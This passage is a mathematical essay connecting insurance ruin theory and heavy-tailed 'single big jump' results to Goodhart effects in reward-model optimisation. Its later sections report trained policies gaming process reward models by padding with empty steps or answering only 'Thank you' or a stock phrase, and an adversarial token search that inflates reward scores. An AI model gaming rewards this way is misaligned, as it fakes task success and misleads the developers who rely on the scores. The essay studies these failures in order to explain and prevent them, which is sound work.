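Asmussen and Klüppelberg (1996), in *Large deviations results for subexponential tails, with applications to insurance risk*, worked out the whole path to ruin for subexponential claims. They say their results essentially confirm "the folklore that level crossing occurs as result of one big jump". Until that jump, the surplus behaves as it would for an insurer that never fails.

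The Bayes argument from the light-tailed case explains why. A first net loss of x is ψ(u − x)/ψ(u) times as common among insurers that end in ruin as among all insurers. With exponential claims this factor is exp(x/6), so a first net loss of €10 million is 5.3 times as common among the failures, however much capital they had. With the Pareto claims and €600 million in capital, it is only about 3 per cent more common. As u grows, the factor tends to 1 for every fixed x, since F_I is long-tailed. In this limit, the ordinary claims of an insurer that ends in ruin have the same distribution as those of any other insurer, so an auditor would find nothing unusual in them, even with decades of data.

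The shortfall at ruin also differs. With exponential claims it averages €1 million, regardless of u. With subexponential claims, Klüppelberg and colleagues show that the shortfall exceeds x with probability close to F̄_I(u + x)/F̄_I(u), so it grows without limit as u does. For the Pareto insurer with €600 million, the median shortfall is about €250 million. The claim that causes ruin has a median of about €1.2 billion, because it must use up all the surplus the insurer holds by then as well as cause the shortfall.

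In both cases the time to ruin grows in proportion to u, but its spread is very different. If an insurer with exponential claims and €600 million goes bankrupt, it takes about 2,500 months, give or take 400. With Pareto claims, a single claim causes ruin without a gradual decline beforehand, so ruin may come early or late. Under the limiting formula, a tenth of the failures come within 14 years and another tenth after more than 500 years.

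### Between the two

Griffin and Maller (2011), in *Path decomposition of ruinous behavior for a general Lévy insurance risk process*, argue that models with an adjustment coefficient leave out the disasters seen in real insurance data. They think subexponential models are so extreme that we can learn very little from the path to ruin. They study a class of models between these two, for which Embrechts and Veraverbeke estimated the probability of ruin in 1982.

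Claims in this class have tails close to exponential. For some positive rate γ, they satisfy two conditions as t grows:

F̄(t + x)/F̄(t) → exp(−γx) for every fixed x,

P(Y₁ + Y₂ > t)/F̄(t) → 2M(γ), with M(γ) finite.

M(γ) is again the average of exp(γY) over claim sizes. Mathematicians call such distributions convolution equivalent. Setting γ = 0 gives M(0) = 1 and turns the second condition into the definition of a subexponential distribution. The exponential distribution falls just outside the class because its M is infinite at its rate. The class includes the earlier light-tailed example that can lack an adjustment coefficient, F̄(y) = exp(−y)/(1 + y)², with γ = 1 and M(1) = 2.

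The factor M(γ) measures how much the smaller claim raises the chance of an extreme sum. If one claim is y, the other has to exceed t − y, and the chance of this is about exp(γy)·F̄(t). The factor exp(γy) would be 1 for a subexponential tail, but here it grows with y, however large t is. Averaging over y gives M(γ)F̄(t), and since either claim can be the large one, the total probability is about 2M(γ)F̄(t). Because larger values of y get more weight, the smaller claim in an extreme sum has its ordinary distribution tilted by γ. In the example, its median rises from €0.25 million to €0.62 million. With n claims, the probability is about nM(γ)ⁿ⁻¹F̄(t), and an extreme sum consists of one large claim and n − 1 tilted ones.

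For ruin, put these probabilities into the Pollaczek–Khinchine sum. If cγ is larger than λ(M(γ) − 1), so that no adjustment coefficient exists, the result is

ψ(u) ≈ λγ(c − λμ)/(cγ − λ(M(γ) − 1))² · F̄(u).

Suppose one claim arrives per month on average, the mean claim is about €0.4 million, as in the example, and the monthly premium is €1.2 million. The formula gives ψ(u) ≈ 20F̄(u). If the surplus followed its average path until a ruinous claim arrived, ψ(u) would be only about 1.3F̄(u). Most of the risk therefore comes from cases where the other claims are also somewhat worse than usual, though a single claim still causes nearly all the damage.

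Griffin and Maller describe the path to ruin for large u. At first the losses follow the process tilted by γ, which in the example means two claims a month instead of one, with the larger median given above. This phase lasts an exponentially distributed time with mean 1/(cγ − λ(M(γ) − 1)), which is five months here and doesn't depend on the insurer's capital. Then one claim takes the losses from near zero to near u. It may cause ruin at once or leave the insurer with a little money that later claims use up. The shortfall stays moderate, as it does with light-tailed claims, but the time to ruin no longer grows with u.

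Changing the premium can change how an insurer is ruined, even when the distribution of claims stays the same. In the example, an adjustment coefficient exists if the monthly premium is less than €1 million. An insurer charging €0.9 million therefore fails through a long accumulation of claims, while one charging €1.2 million fails through a single claim after a few bad months.

Whether a distribution has a heavy or light tail is therefore a good but inexact guide to how sums become extreme. Beck and colleagues' class, defined directly by the single big jump, contains every subexponential and every convolution-equivalent distribution. Xu, Scheutzow and Wang found that it also contains light-tailed distributions whose tails aren't even roughly proportional to those of any convolution-equivalent distribution. It excludes the normal and exponential distributions.

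## If value and error are independent, which one makes a score extreme?

Suppose half of a language model's answers to a question are right and half are wrong, so the true value V is 1 or 0 with equal chance. A reward model scores each answer with an error X that is independent of V, and we see only the score U = V + X. If the score is t, then either the answer is right and the error was t − 1, or the answer is wrong and the error was t. Bayes' rule compares how common these two errors are. If f is the density of X, then

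P(V = 1 | U = t) = f(t − 1) / (f(t − 1) + f(t)).

The table shows this chance for three error distributions. The power-law error has density 2(1 + x)⁻³ for x ≥ 0, so its tail index is 2. The exponential error has rate 1, and the normal error has mean 0 and variance 1.

| Score t | Power-law error | Exponential error | Normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
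| 10 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.9999 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

With the power-law error, an answer that scores 1 is a much better bet than one that scores 100. An error of 99 is only about 3 per cent more common than an error of 100, so a score of 100 hardly helps to tell a right answer from a wrong one. With the exponential error, an error of t − 1 is 2.7 times as common as an error of t for any score t of at least 1, so a higher score gives no more information than a score of 1. With the normal error, the ratio grows with the score, and an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as common as an error of 10.

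### Three outcomes for a bounded true value

In October 2026, Gui and colleagues proved a general version of this result for any true value with a lower and an upper limit. It depends on how steeply the logarithm of the error's density falls,

s(x) = −d/dx ln f(x).

For the power-law error above, s(x) is 3/(1 + x), which shrinks to zero as x grows. For the exponential error it is always 1, and for the normal error it is x, which increases without limit.

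Suppose s(x) tends to a limit λ as x grows. (λ no longer stands for the rate at which claims arrive.) An answer with true value v reaches the score t only if its error is t − v. For large t, such an error is about exp(λv) times as common as an error of t. Among answers with a very high score, each value v therefore has its base frequency multiplied by exp(λv), and the average of V tends to

m(λ) = E[V·exp(λV)] / E[exp(λV)].

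This is the same exponential tilting that describes a ruined insurer's claims in the light-tailed case. Here it reweights the distribution of the true value, and the tail of the error determines how strong the tilt is.

| Limit λ | Errors of this kind | Average of V at extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pareto, lognormal, Student's t | returns to the prior mean |
| positive and finite | exponential, Laplace (a two-sided exponential), logistic | levels off between the prior mean and the maximum |
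| infinite | normal | rises to the maximum |

Gui and colleagues also calculate how fast the advantage disappears as the score rises when errors follow a power law. If the error has tail index α, the average V at score t exceeds the prior mean by about (α + 1)·Var(V)/t. In the opening example, this is 0.75/t, or 0.0075 at a score of 100.

If s(x) never decreases, as with normal and exponential errors, the average of V never falls as the score rises, whatever distribution V has. For any other error distribution, there is some two-valued V that is less likely to take its better value as the score rises over some range.

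A reward model belongs in the first row of the table even if only a small share of its errors come from a heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose the error follows the power law once in 1,000 times and is standard normal otherwise. The chance that an answer is right then rises from 0.92 at a score of 3 to 0.97 at a score of 4, falls to 0.65 at a score of 6, and drifts back towards one half after that. Only about one answer in 1,350 scores 4 or more, and about one in 41,000 scores 6 or more, so a developer who tested the model on a thousand answers would probably see nothing wrong.

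Gui and colleagues checked the three outcomes by simulating best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, with n up to 512. They drew the true value V from a uniform distribution and set the correlation between score and value at six levels from 0.5 to 0.95. As n grew, the average true value never fell with normal errors and levelled off with Laplace errors. With Student's t errors of tail index 2.5, 3, 4 and 6, it rose and then fell at all six correlations. With a tail index of 30, it was still rising at n = 512, although this error belongs to the same class under the theorem. The advantage over random choice shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/α), where α is the tail index. At n = 512, this factor is still 0.81 for α = 30, compared with 0.08 for α = 2.5.

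With heavier tails, the best n is very small. For a V that is 0 or 1 with equal chance, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best n is 5 for Student's t errors with tail index 1, 11 for index 3, and between 22 and 24 for index 5. Making the errors three times as large hardly changes these numbers and mainly reduces the gain at the best n.

### True values without an upper limit

If V can be arbitrarily large, an optimiser might hope for unlimited improvement. With normal distributions it gets this. If V and X are independent normals with mean zero, then

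E[V | U = t] = t · Var(V)/Var(U).

The essay *How much do you believe your results?* applies this rule to an example in which value and noise have equal variance, so it divides the raw performance by 2. If the error has four times the variance of V, the expected true value is only a fifth of the score, but it still keeps growing as the score grows.

Kwa and colleagues prove in their Theorem 6 that the normal distribution isn't essential. Suppose the error's tail satisfies

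F̄_X(t + 1)/F̄_X(t) → 0,

so that each further unit of error eventually becomes almost impossibly rare compared with the one before. Then for any V that has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average of V among answers with U ≥ t grows without limit as t does.

The argument is short. Pick any level c, however high, and let p be the chance that V exceeds c + 1. An answer with V below c needs an error above t − c to reach the threshold, while an answer with V above c + 1 can manage with an error of t − c − 1. Among answers that reach the threshold, the ratio of those with V below c to those with V above c + 1 is therefore at most

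F̄_X(t − c) / (p · F̄_X(t − c − 1)),

which tends to zero. Nearly all the high scorers then have a true value of at least c. The few that fall short can't pull the average down much, because selecting for a high score tends to remove the worst of them first. Since c was arbitrary, the average has no limit.

We can understand all these cases by comparing how quickly each term becomes less likely as it grows. Raising a standard normal term from x to x + 0.1 multiplies its probability density by about exp(−0.1x), so each further increase lowers the density by a larger factor than the last. If V and X are both standard normal, a high score is therefore most likely to arise when each supplies half of it.

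If the error is exponential with rate λ, its density falls by the same proportion with each extra unit, however large the error already is. The density of a standard normal V falls proportionally faster as V grows, and the two rates match at V = λ. At high scores, V is therefore typically near λ, and further increases in the score come from the error. With λ = 1, the average true value approaches 1 as the score rises, so it is nearly the same at a score of 10 as at 1,000. It levels off even though V has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed. Theorem 6 doesn't apply because F̄_X(t + 1)/F̄_X(t) stays at 1/e instead of tending to zero.

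The effect of an exponential error X on V also depends on V's tail. If V is exponential with the same rate as X, then given a score of t, V is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and t. If V is exponential with twice the rate of X, its average levels off at twice its prior mean as t grows. If V has half the rate of X, the error's average levels off instead, and V supplies nearly all of an extreme score.

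Error can dominate an extreme score with a lighter tail than a single claim needs to ruin a well-capitalised insurer. If claims are exponential, such an insurer fails, if at all, through hundreds of slightly unfavourable claims. The claims all have the same distribution, so the excess is no more likely to come from one than from another, and an insurer with more capital simply receives more claims before it fails. A score U = V + X has only two terms, and their distributions can differ. Once a further unit of true value reduces the probability more than a further unit of error does, the error accounts for all further growth in the score. An exponential error therefore has a heavy enough tail to stop a normally distributed V from improving, even though exponential claims are harmless by the insurer's standard.

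### What heavy-tailed error does

As a subexponential error grows, each further unit increase lowers its probability density by a smaller percentage. For the power-law error in the opening example, the density falls by about 23 per cent between 10 and 11, but by only 3 per cent between 100 and 101. Once an extreme score contains a large error, an even higher score is therefore most likely to come from that same error being larger.

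Kwa and colleagues turn this into a limit in their Theorem 5. V and X are independent, V has a finite mean, and X is subexponential. V's tail must also be lighter than X's by more than a factor of t, which means that for some p > 1,

t^p · F̄_V(t)/F̄_X(t) → 0.

Then E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V] as t grows, so picking an answer with an extremely high score is, on average, about as good as picking at random.

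The proof tracks how selection changes the frequency of each true value v. An answer with V = v passes the threshold t with probability F̄_X(t − v), and an answer with V = 0 passes with probability F̄_X(t). The first probability divided by the second is the weight that selection gives to v. Kwa and colleagues choose a function h(t) that grows to infinity, but slowly enough that F̄_X(t − h(t)) and F̄_X(t) are nearly equal. For Pareto errors with tail index 2, h(t) can be the square root of t. At t = 10,000, h(t) is then 100, and an error above 9,900 is only 2 per cent more common than one above 10,000. They then divide the possible values of V into four regions.

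| True value V | What happens to it at a high threshold |
|---|---|
| below −h(t) | Such values are rare to begin with, and selection makes them rarer. |
| between −h(t) and h(t) | The error's tail is so flat that all these values have a weight close to 1, so V keeps its base distribution. |
| between h(t) and t − h(t) | Value and error must both be fairly large, which is very unlikely when the error is subexponential. |
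| above t − h(t) | V reaches the threshold nearly alone, which is much rarer than X doing so. |

As t grows, the second region comes to include almost every answer, and inside it selection on the score gives every value of V the same weight. V therefore has the same distribution as in an answer that nobody selected. This is the single big jump, in which one term, here the error, makes the score extreme. Similarly, when one huge claim ruins an insurer, its ordinary claims look like any other insurer's.

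### Why V's tail must be lighter by more than a factor of t

By the rule for independent terms with unequal tails, the error produces nearly all extreme scores if V's tail is lighter than X's by a factor that keeps growing, however slowly. This alone does not guarantee that the average of V returns to the prior mean, because V is about t or more in the rare answers where it is the large term, and a few values that large can still raise the average.

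Take Pareto distributions that start at 1, with tail index 3 for V and 2 for X. The chance that V is the large term is about

t⁻³ / (t⁻² + t⁻³) = 1/(t + 1),

which vanishes as t grows. When V is the large term, however, its average is about 1.5t. These answers therefore contribute 1.5t/(t + 1) to the average of V, which tends to 1.5. The remaining answers contribute the prior mean, which is also 1.5. E[V | U ≥ t] thus tends to 3, twice the prior mean.

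At t = 1,000, about 999 in 1,000 high-scoring answers are no better than random ones, and the rest have an average true value of 1,500. Someone who picks a single high-scoring answer will nearly always gain nothing, but checking a few thousand by hand will probably turn up one with a very high true value.

For any Pareto tails, let a be the tail index of V and b that of X. The answers in which V is the large term add roughly a constant times t^(1 − (a − b)) to the average true value. If a − b is more than 1, this contribution shrinks to zero as t grows, and Theorem 5 applies. If a − b is 1, the average approaches a limit above the prior mean, as in the example. If a − b is between 0 and 1, the average grows without limit, even though error causes nearly every extreme score. With a = 2.5 and b = 2, V causes only about one in 100 high scores at t = 10,000, but the average true value is about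 167, a hundred times the prior mean.

The single big jump shows which term made the score extreme, but that alone doesn't determine how good the high-scoring answers are on average. The average also depends on how large V is in the rare cases where V is responsible.

### When V's tail is as heavy as the error's, or heavier

Theorem 5 applies whichever term is the true value and whichever is the error, so we can exchange their roles. If V is subexponential and X has a tail lighter by more than a factor of t, the average error among high scorers returns to its ordinary mean, and nearly all of an extreme score is true value. A reward model like this becomes more trustworthy as the score rises, in the sense that its error shrinks relative to the score.

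If V and X have the same subexponential distribution, each is the large term in half of the extreme scores. By symmetry, the average of V given U = t is t/2, as it is for two standard normals. When the score is 100, the true value is almost certainly within a few units of 50 in the normal case, but with Pareto distributions it is close to either 100 or its ordinary level, and hardly ever near 50. A second, independent check on the high-scoring answers would be very useful in the Pareto case, since it would only have to separate excellent answers from ordinary ones.

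Bayesian statisticians reached similar conclusions by treating the base distribution of V and the observed score as two sources of information about V. An extreme score puts these sources in conflict, because V is probably ordinary under the base distribution but would have to be enormous to match the score. *Robustness to outliers in location–scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015) credits Bruno de Finetti with first describing how such conflicts are resolved, and reports that heavy-tailed models usually favour the source with the lighter tail.

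If V is standard normal and X has a Cauchy distribution, whose tail index is 1, an extreme score t barely changes what we should believe about V. If V is Cauchy and X is normal, V must be close to t. If both are normal, the estimate of V is a compromise between its mean and t, halfway if V and X have equal variances. The 2015 paper calls such compromises undesirable because they can fall where neither the base distribution nor the score supports them. This is a reason to doubt the normal formula for proxy scores. With equal variances, it gives t/2 at every score, even one so extreme that the more natural conclusion is that one of the two normal distributions was a bad assumption.

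In their review, *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, O'Hagan and Pericchi collect formal proofs for models ranging from one observation of one quantity to many unknowns. They warn that these proofs don't begin to cover models as complex as those in routine use.

### Useless and harmful optimisation

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the same sum, but they measure the correlation between U and V among the answers in the top fraction of scores. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation tends to zero, making further optimisation useless, and strong if it becomes negative, making further optimisation harmful.

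Their simplest case has V uniform between 0 and 1 and an exponential error with rate λ. Once the threshold is above 1, the correlation is exactly zero, and the average of V stays at

1/(1 − exp(−λ)) − 1/λ.

The mean true value of answers above the threshold is 0.51 for λ = 0.1, 0.58 for λ = 1 and 0.90 for λ = 10, compared with a prior mean of 0.5. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so the amount by which an answer's score exceeds the threshold has the same distribution whatever the answer's true value. Ranking the answers above the threshold by score is therefore no better than ranking them at random.

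With normal distributions the correlation also tends to zero, but very slowly. If V and X are independent standard normals, it is 0.71 over all answers, 0.30 within the top one per cent, and about 0.19 within the top millionth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang count this as a very weak form of Goodhart's law. But the correlation describes how well the score ranks answers above a high threshold, not how good those answers are. Their average true value rises without limit as the threshold rises, even though the correlation disappears.

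With a uniform V and a power-law error, the correlation becomes negative before it returns to zero. If the error has tail index 3, errors above any high level average one and a half times that level. At a threshold of 11, a worthless answer with V = 0 needs an error of at least 11, and those that pass score 16.5 on average. A perfect answer with V = 1 needs an error of only 10, and those that pass score 16 on average. The worse answers score higher because they need larger errors to pass, and the average amount by which a power-law error exceeds the level needed grows in proportion to that level. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plots, the average of V first rises with the threshold and then drops sharply back to its value without optimisation.

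They also treat power-law tails for both terms. If V has the heavier tail, the correlation tends to 1, so the score becomes an excellent guide. If the error has the heavier tail, their theorem gives a negative correlation in every case, but it requires the constant in their formula to be positive, which is true only if the two tail indices differ by more than 1. If the indices differ by less than 1, the formula gives a positive correlation that fades to zero. This agrees with the Pareto calculation above, in which the average true value keeps growing in just those cases.

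A negative correlation may appear only under extreme selection. In one example, where the error is small and has tail index 2.5 and the true value has tail index 6, the negative correlation begins at about the top one in four million scores.

For a uniform V and a lognormal error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang have only numerical results. As the threshold increases, the average of V seems to rise, fall, and then rise again to a higher level than before, but they have no proof and doubt that the computation is reliable. By the three-case theorem, the average of V eventually returns to its prior mean when the error is lognormal, so the second rise must either end at some higher threshold or be a numerical artefact.

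### Is a return to the prior mean a catastrophe?

Kwa and colleagues call the outcome of Theorem 5 "catastrophic Goodhart". Some readers objected to the name because, if the worst result of heavy optimisation is an answer as good as a random one, the optimiser has only returned to its starting point. A company might even conclude that it can optimise as hard as it likes without doing harm.

The mathematics behind this objection is correct when the errors are independent of value. If the error is fixed at x, an answer passes the threshold when V is at least t − x, and setting a minimum for V can't lower its average. This holds for every x, and V has the same distribution whatever the error is, so E[V | U ≥ t] is never below the prior mean. "Harmful" optimisation in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's independent cases therefore means losing an earlier gain in average value.

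Kwa and Thomas, who had first presented the result in an online post, replied that they chose the word to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the standard term for a neural network completely losing one skill while learning another. They also questioned whether the starting point is harmless. A developer who uses reward training to make a language model safe has failed if the trained model is no safer than the untrained one. If a system is capable enough to change the world drastically, an average choice among everything it could do might be a disaster.

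The reply seems right about what is at stake, but the objection is right that the theorem doesn't imply such a disaster. How bad the prior mean is depends on the base distribution. The theorem requires V to have a finite mean and a much lighter upper tail than the error, and V can meet both conditions whether its average is good or terrible. If the base distribution is a language model's ordinary answers to homework questions, returning to its average wastes some computing power and loses whatever a milder selection would have gained. The guarantee that the average true value won't fall below the prior mean also depends entirely on independence. If errors tend to be larger for worse answers, selecting for a high score can push it lower.

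## What changes when the score is a total of many parts?

An agent that books a trip may take two hundred steps, and a reward model may score each of them. A grader may award points for forty separate criteria, from correct arithmetic to polite wording. In both cases the proxy score U is a total, U₁ + … + U_n, and each part has its own true value and its own error. (Here n is the number of parts, not the number of answers in best-of-n.)

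If a score is the total of a fixed number of independent, subexponential parts, a high enough total is nearly always due to one part. The threshold depends on the number of parts, and with thousands of them it may be higher than ordinary selection ever reaches.

### Where a single part takes over

Suppose the parts are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their tail probability F̄(x) falls roughly like x^(−α), with tail index α above 2. Their total, S_n, has a standard deviation of √n. By the central limit theorem, many small excesses together push S_n above x with a probability of roughly exp(−x²/(2n)). A single part does so with a probability of about nF̄(x), or roughly n·x^(−α). Many small excesses are the far more likely explanation at moderate x, but their probability falls much faster as x grows.

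The two probabilities are equal when x²/(2n) = α ln x − ln n. At that point x is larger than √n only by a slowly growing factor, so ln x is about half of ln n, and the equation gives

x ≈ √((α − 2)·n·ln n).

Denisov, Dieker and Shneer prove in *Large Deviations for Random Walks Under Subexponentiality* (2008) that this is the right scale. For any constant s greater than α − 2, the ratio of P(S_n > x) to nF̄(x) tends to 1 as n grows, uniformly over all x above √(s·n·ln n). They credit A. Nagaev with the result for power-law tails.

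With n = 10,000 and α = 4, the formula gives a boundary of about 430, or 4.3 standard deviations. The table compares the two explanations for parts that follow Student's t distribution with tail index 4, rescaled to variance 1.

| Standard deviations above the mean | Many small excesses | One large part |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 × 10⁻³ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4.3 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
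| 6 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 8 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

The explanations actually balance near 5.2 standard deviations. The formula gives a different figure because it leaves out terms that become negligible only for enormous n. A total 3 standard deviations up is still a joint effect, since it takes an average excess of only 0.03 per part. A total 6 standard deviations up still normally comes from a single part of around 600, even though the largest of 10,000 such parts is usually about 10.

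The boundary moves outwards as parts are added, from 3.0 standard deviations for 100 parts to 5.3 for a million, by the same formula. If α is below 2, the variance is infinite and there is no such gap. A single part then explains every total rare enough for nF̄(x) to be small, provided the lower tail is no heavier than the upper one.

People often look at the average score per part instead of the total. An average that is 0.1 too high is off by one standard deviation when there are 100 parts and by ten when there are 10,000. The same average therefore suggests many small excesses in a short task, but one huge part in a long one.

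The boundary also affects how much of a high total is true value. Suppose each of 10,000 parts has a normal true value and an independent Student's t error of equal variance, with tail index 4. Among totals at least 3 standard deviations above the mean, the true values contribute about 1.6 standard deviations on average, which is half of the excess. Among totals at least 8 standard deviations above the mean, they contribute only about 0.3, because one huge error accounts for nearly all of the excess. The share of true value in moderately high totals is therefore a poor guide to the share in the highest ones.

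### Two conditions behind the boundary

The formula nF̄(x) is accurate only if two conditions hold, which Denisov and colleagues treat separately. First, many small excesses must be unlikely to add up to x, which is the condition used above. Second, F̄(x − √n) must be close to F̄(x), because the other parts ordinarily fluctuate by about √n in total, so the large part may need to supply only x − √n.

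For power-law tails, insensitivity holds once x is much larger than √n, so the condition on small excesses determines the boundary. For lognormal tails, both conditions start to hold when x is of order √n·ln n, and the formula holds only when x is much larger than that.

When tails fall faster but are still heavy, insensitivity becomes the stricter requirement. Suppose F̄(x) falls like exp(−√x) and the parts again have variance 1. Small excesses stop mattering at around n^(2/3), which is 464 for n = 10,000, but the tail is insensitive only when x is much larger than n. Between those levels, one part supplies most of the total and the others supply the rest. At x = 1,600, the most likely split has the other parts contributing about 125 together, which makes the probability of such a total roughly twice nF̄(x).

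### When the steps are not alike

The steps of a real task don't all have the same distribution. A coding agent might spend most of its time editing files, where its reward model is fairly reliable, and some of it reading web pages, where the model occasionally makes enormous errors. Foss and colleagues cover such cases with a modulated random walk, in which a background state changes from step to step and determines the distribution of each step. Given the sequence of states, the steps are independent. Palmowski uses the same construction for car insurers, whose claims depend on road conditions.

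The theorem compares every state with one reference tail F̄. A state has weight 1 if its steps have this tail, ½ if large steps are half as common, and 0 if its tail is much lighter. Let C be the average weight over the long-run share of time spent in each state, and suppose the walk falls by a on average per step. If the area under F̄ is subexponential in the sense used for ruin, then for large u

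P(the walk ever exceeds u) ≈ (C/a) × (area under F̄ beyond u).

The background state changes only the constant C, and one large jump still accounts for most of an extreme total. If the coding agent spends 20 per cent of its steps on web pages with weight 1 and the other 80 per cent on edits with weight 0, C is 0.2. Nearly every extreme total then contains one huge error on a web page.

The walk may rise on average in some states, provided long spells in those states are rare enough. Foss and colleagues show why with an example in which every step adds 1 on average, but the first step of each cycle also subtracts a large fixed amount. The walk therefore climbs after the first step of each cycle but falls in the long run. To climb by 1,000, it needs either one step of about 1,000 or a cycle of about 1,000 ordinary steps. They choose distributions that make long cycles more common than large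 steps, so an extreme level usually comes from a long cycle in which no step looks unusual.

A long spell can count as the single big jump. Vezzani and colleagues study a walker that moves at a fixed speed v, in flights whose lengths follow a power law. The walker covers little ground in any one moment, but when it ends up very far from its start, one long flight is usually responsible. The fixed speed only limits the distance to vT in a total time T and leaves fewer opportunities for the longest flights to begin.

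### One exploited step or many overrated ones

These results suggest that a step-by-step reward can go wrong in two ways. A policy (the model in training) may find one step that the reward model greatly overrates, or it may find steps that are each slightly overrated. An auditor could distinguish these cases by deleting the highest-scoring step. The total would return to an ordinary level in the first case and hardly change in the second.

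A cap on each step's reward prevents a large total caused by one extreme part, but not one caused by small excesses across many parts. With the 10,000 parts from before and a cap of 10, one part of 600 adds at most 10 to the total. If a total of 300 comes from an excess of 0.03 in every part, the cap removes almost none of it.

A steady overestimate is also worse than the random excesses in the table, because it doesn't depend on luck. If a reward model overrates every step by 0.03, the error in the total after n steps is 0.03n. This exceeds the random spread, √n, after about 1,100 steps, and a policy that controls the length of its answer can make the error arbitrarily large by adding steps.

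The best evidence comes from process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct answers and adding the process reward model's score for every step. No step could score more than 1, but the language model reached a total of 146 on one problem by writing a few sensible-looking steps and then a long series of empty ones, some just a single word or an emoji. The empty steps shown in the example scored only between 0.12 and 0.20, but each added to the total. Accuracy on the test problems fell from 25 to 11 per cent after one pass through the training data, while rewarding correct answers alone raised it to 31 per cent.

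This fits the prediction that a cap leaves small overestimates untouched. It doesn't test the other half of the prediction, that one huge step would dominate without a cap. That would require step scores with a heavy upper tail, which bounded scores don't have.

The argument is still an inference from the mathematics when applied to scores over many criteria. If a rubric has 40 criteria worth one point each, exploiting one adds at most one point, so a very high total that is wrong must be wrong on many criteria. If one criterion carries half of the weight, exploiting it may be enough to produce a misleadingly high total. With a fixed rubric, at least, the total can't be raised by adding more parts.

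### Other ways to combine the steps

Averaging the step scores instead of adding them up can still reward padding. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for agents that operate computers, averages its step scores so that a longer run earns nothing extra merely for having more steps. But if a solution has four steps that score 1 and one that scores 0, adding fifteen trivial but correct steps raises its average from 0.8 to 0.95. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports behaviour of this sort. When the average step score made up 40 per cent of the reward and a verdict on the whole solution made up the other 60, the number of steps and the reward both rose steadily during training. Under another of its schemes, the policy collapsed to solutions with a single step.

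Gao and colleagues also padded correct solutions by hand, repeating the last sentence. With enough repetitions, the padded version ranked above the original both when the score was divided by length and when a penalty was subtracted for each step. They propose two other remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero, so good steps add nothing to the total and bad ones lower it. Delta replaces each step's score with the difference between adjacent steps' scores. When these differences are added up, everything cancels except the first step's score, which is at most 1.

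| Reward in training | Accuracy on the MATH test set (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9 |
| Correct answers only | 30.6 |
| Plus summed step scores (after one pass) | 11.2 |
| Plus Clip | 30.3 |
| Plus Delta | 30.7 |
| Plus Clip and Delta | 31.4 |

Both methods prevent the collapse, but they improve on rewarding correct answers alone by less than one percentage point. In related later work, *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) rewards changes in average accuracy between steps, because raw accuracies are never negative and so can't penalise a useless step. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a step earns credit only if it makes the correct answer more likely than every earlier step did. These credits resemble the records in the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, and their sum is the highest level reached minus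 the starting level, so repeating a step adds nothing.

*SCOPE-RL* (2026) multiplies bounded quality factors instead of adding them, because in a sum extra length can offset poor quality. It keeps its penalty factors above zero so that one bad category can't reduce the whole reward to zero.

A more drastic change is to score a solution by its worst step. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared this with the usual sum. Training with the sum collapsed after 25 updates, even when they added rewards for verified answers. The policy learned to write the kind of preliminary thinking that their process reward model rated highly, without solving the problem. By update 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was around 30 per cent, compared with 39.5 before training. With the worst-step score, it reached 49.3 per cent.

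The probability that the smallest of n independent step scores exceeds x is F̄(x)ⁿ. If the scores have tail index α, their minimum has tail index nα, so one hugely overrated step can't produce an extreme minimum when the other scores are ordinary. Small overestimates don't add up either. But the exponent n also favours short solutions. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of passing some level, a one-step solution passes it 90 per cent of the time and a twenty-step solution 12 per cent.

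Policies have exploited this weakness. After 270 updates in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the minimum-based reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply, and the policy was answering mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised average accuracy to 53.3 per cent. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports an even quicker failure with a different process reward model, also using the score of the worst step. Within 100 updates the policy had a perfect reward of 1.0 and an accuracy of zero. It answered every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which contains no mistake to penalise.

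The same minimum-based model had resisted another attack, in which Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. For a small process reward model scored by its last step, the tokens raised the average score on unseen problems from 0.31 to 0.92. For the minimum-based model, the average fell slightly. They suggest that raising one step's score lowers others, which would be an advantage of using the minimum. But the average also barely changed for a larger model scored by its last step, so the minimum may not fully explain the resistance.

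### The missing premium

The ruin formulas, including the one for modulated walks, assume a steady downward drift, which for an insurer comes from premiums. A sum of positive step scores has no such drift. Gao and colleagues' original reward is like an insurer that pays claims but collects no premiums. Asking for the probability that the total ever passes a high level makes little sense, because a policy can pass any level by continuing to write.

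A penalty for each step could play the role of the premium. An insurer's premium only has to exceed the average claim, but a policy can repeat whichever step scores highest, so the penalty has to exceed the score of the most overrated step it can repeat. A penalty that high may also discourage useful steps. This requirement may be why the penalty in Gao and colleagues' tests failed against padding. Clip avoids the problem because it makes the best repeatable step score exactly zero, which stops the upward drift without creating the downward drift that the ruin formulas assume.

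When the number of parts is fixed, as in a rubric, no drift is needed. Denisov and colleagues' results apply once each part's mean is subtracted, so they carry over more directly than the probability of ruin does.

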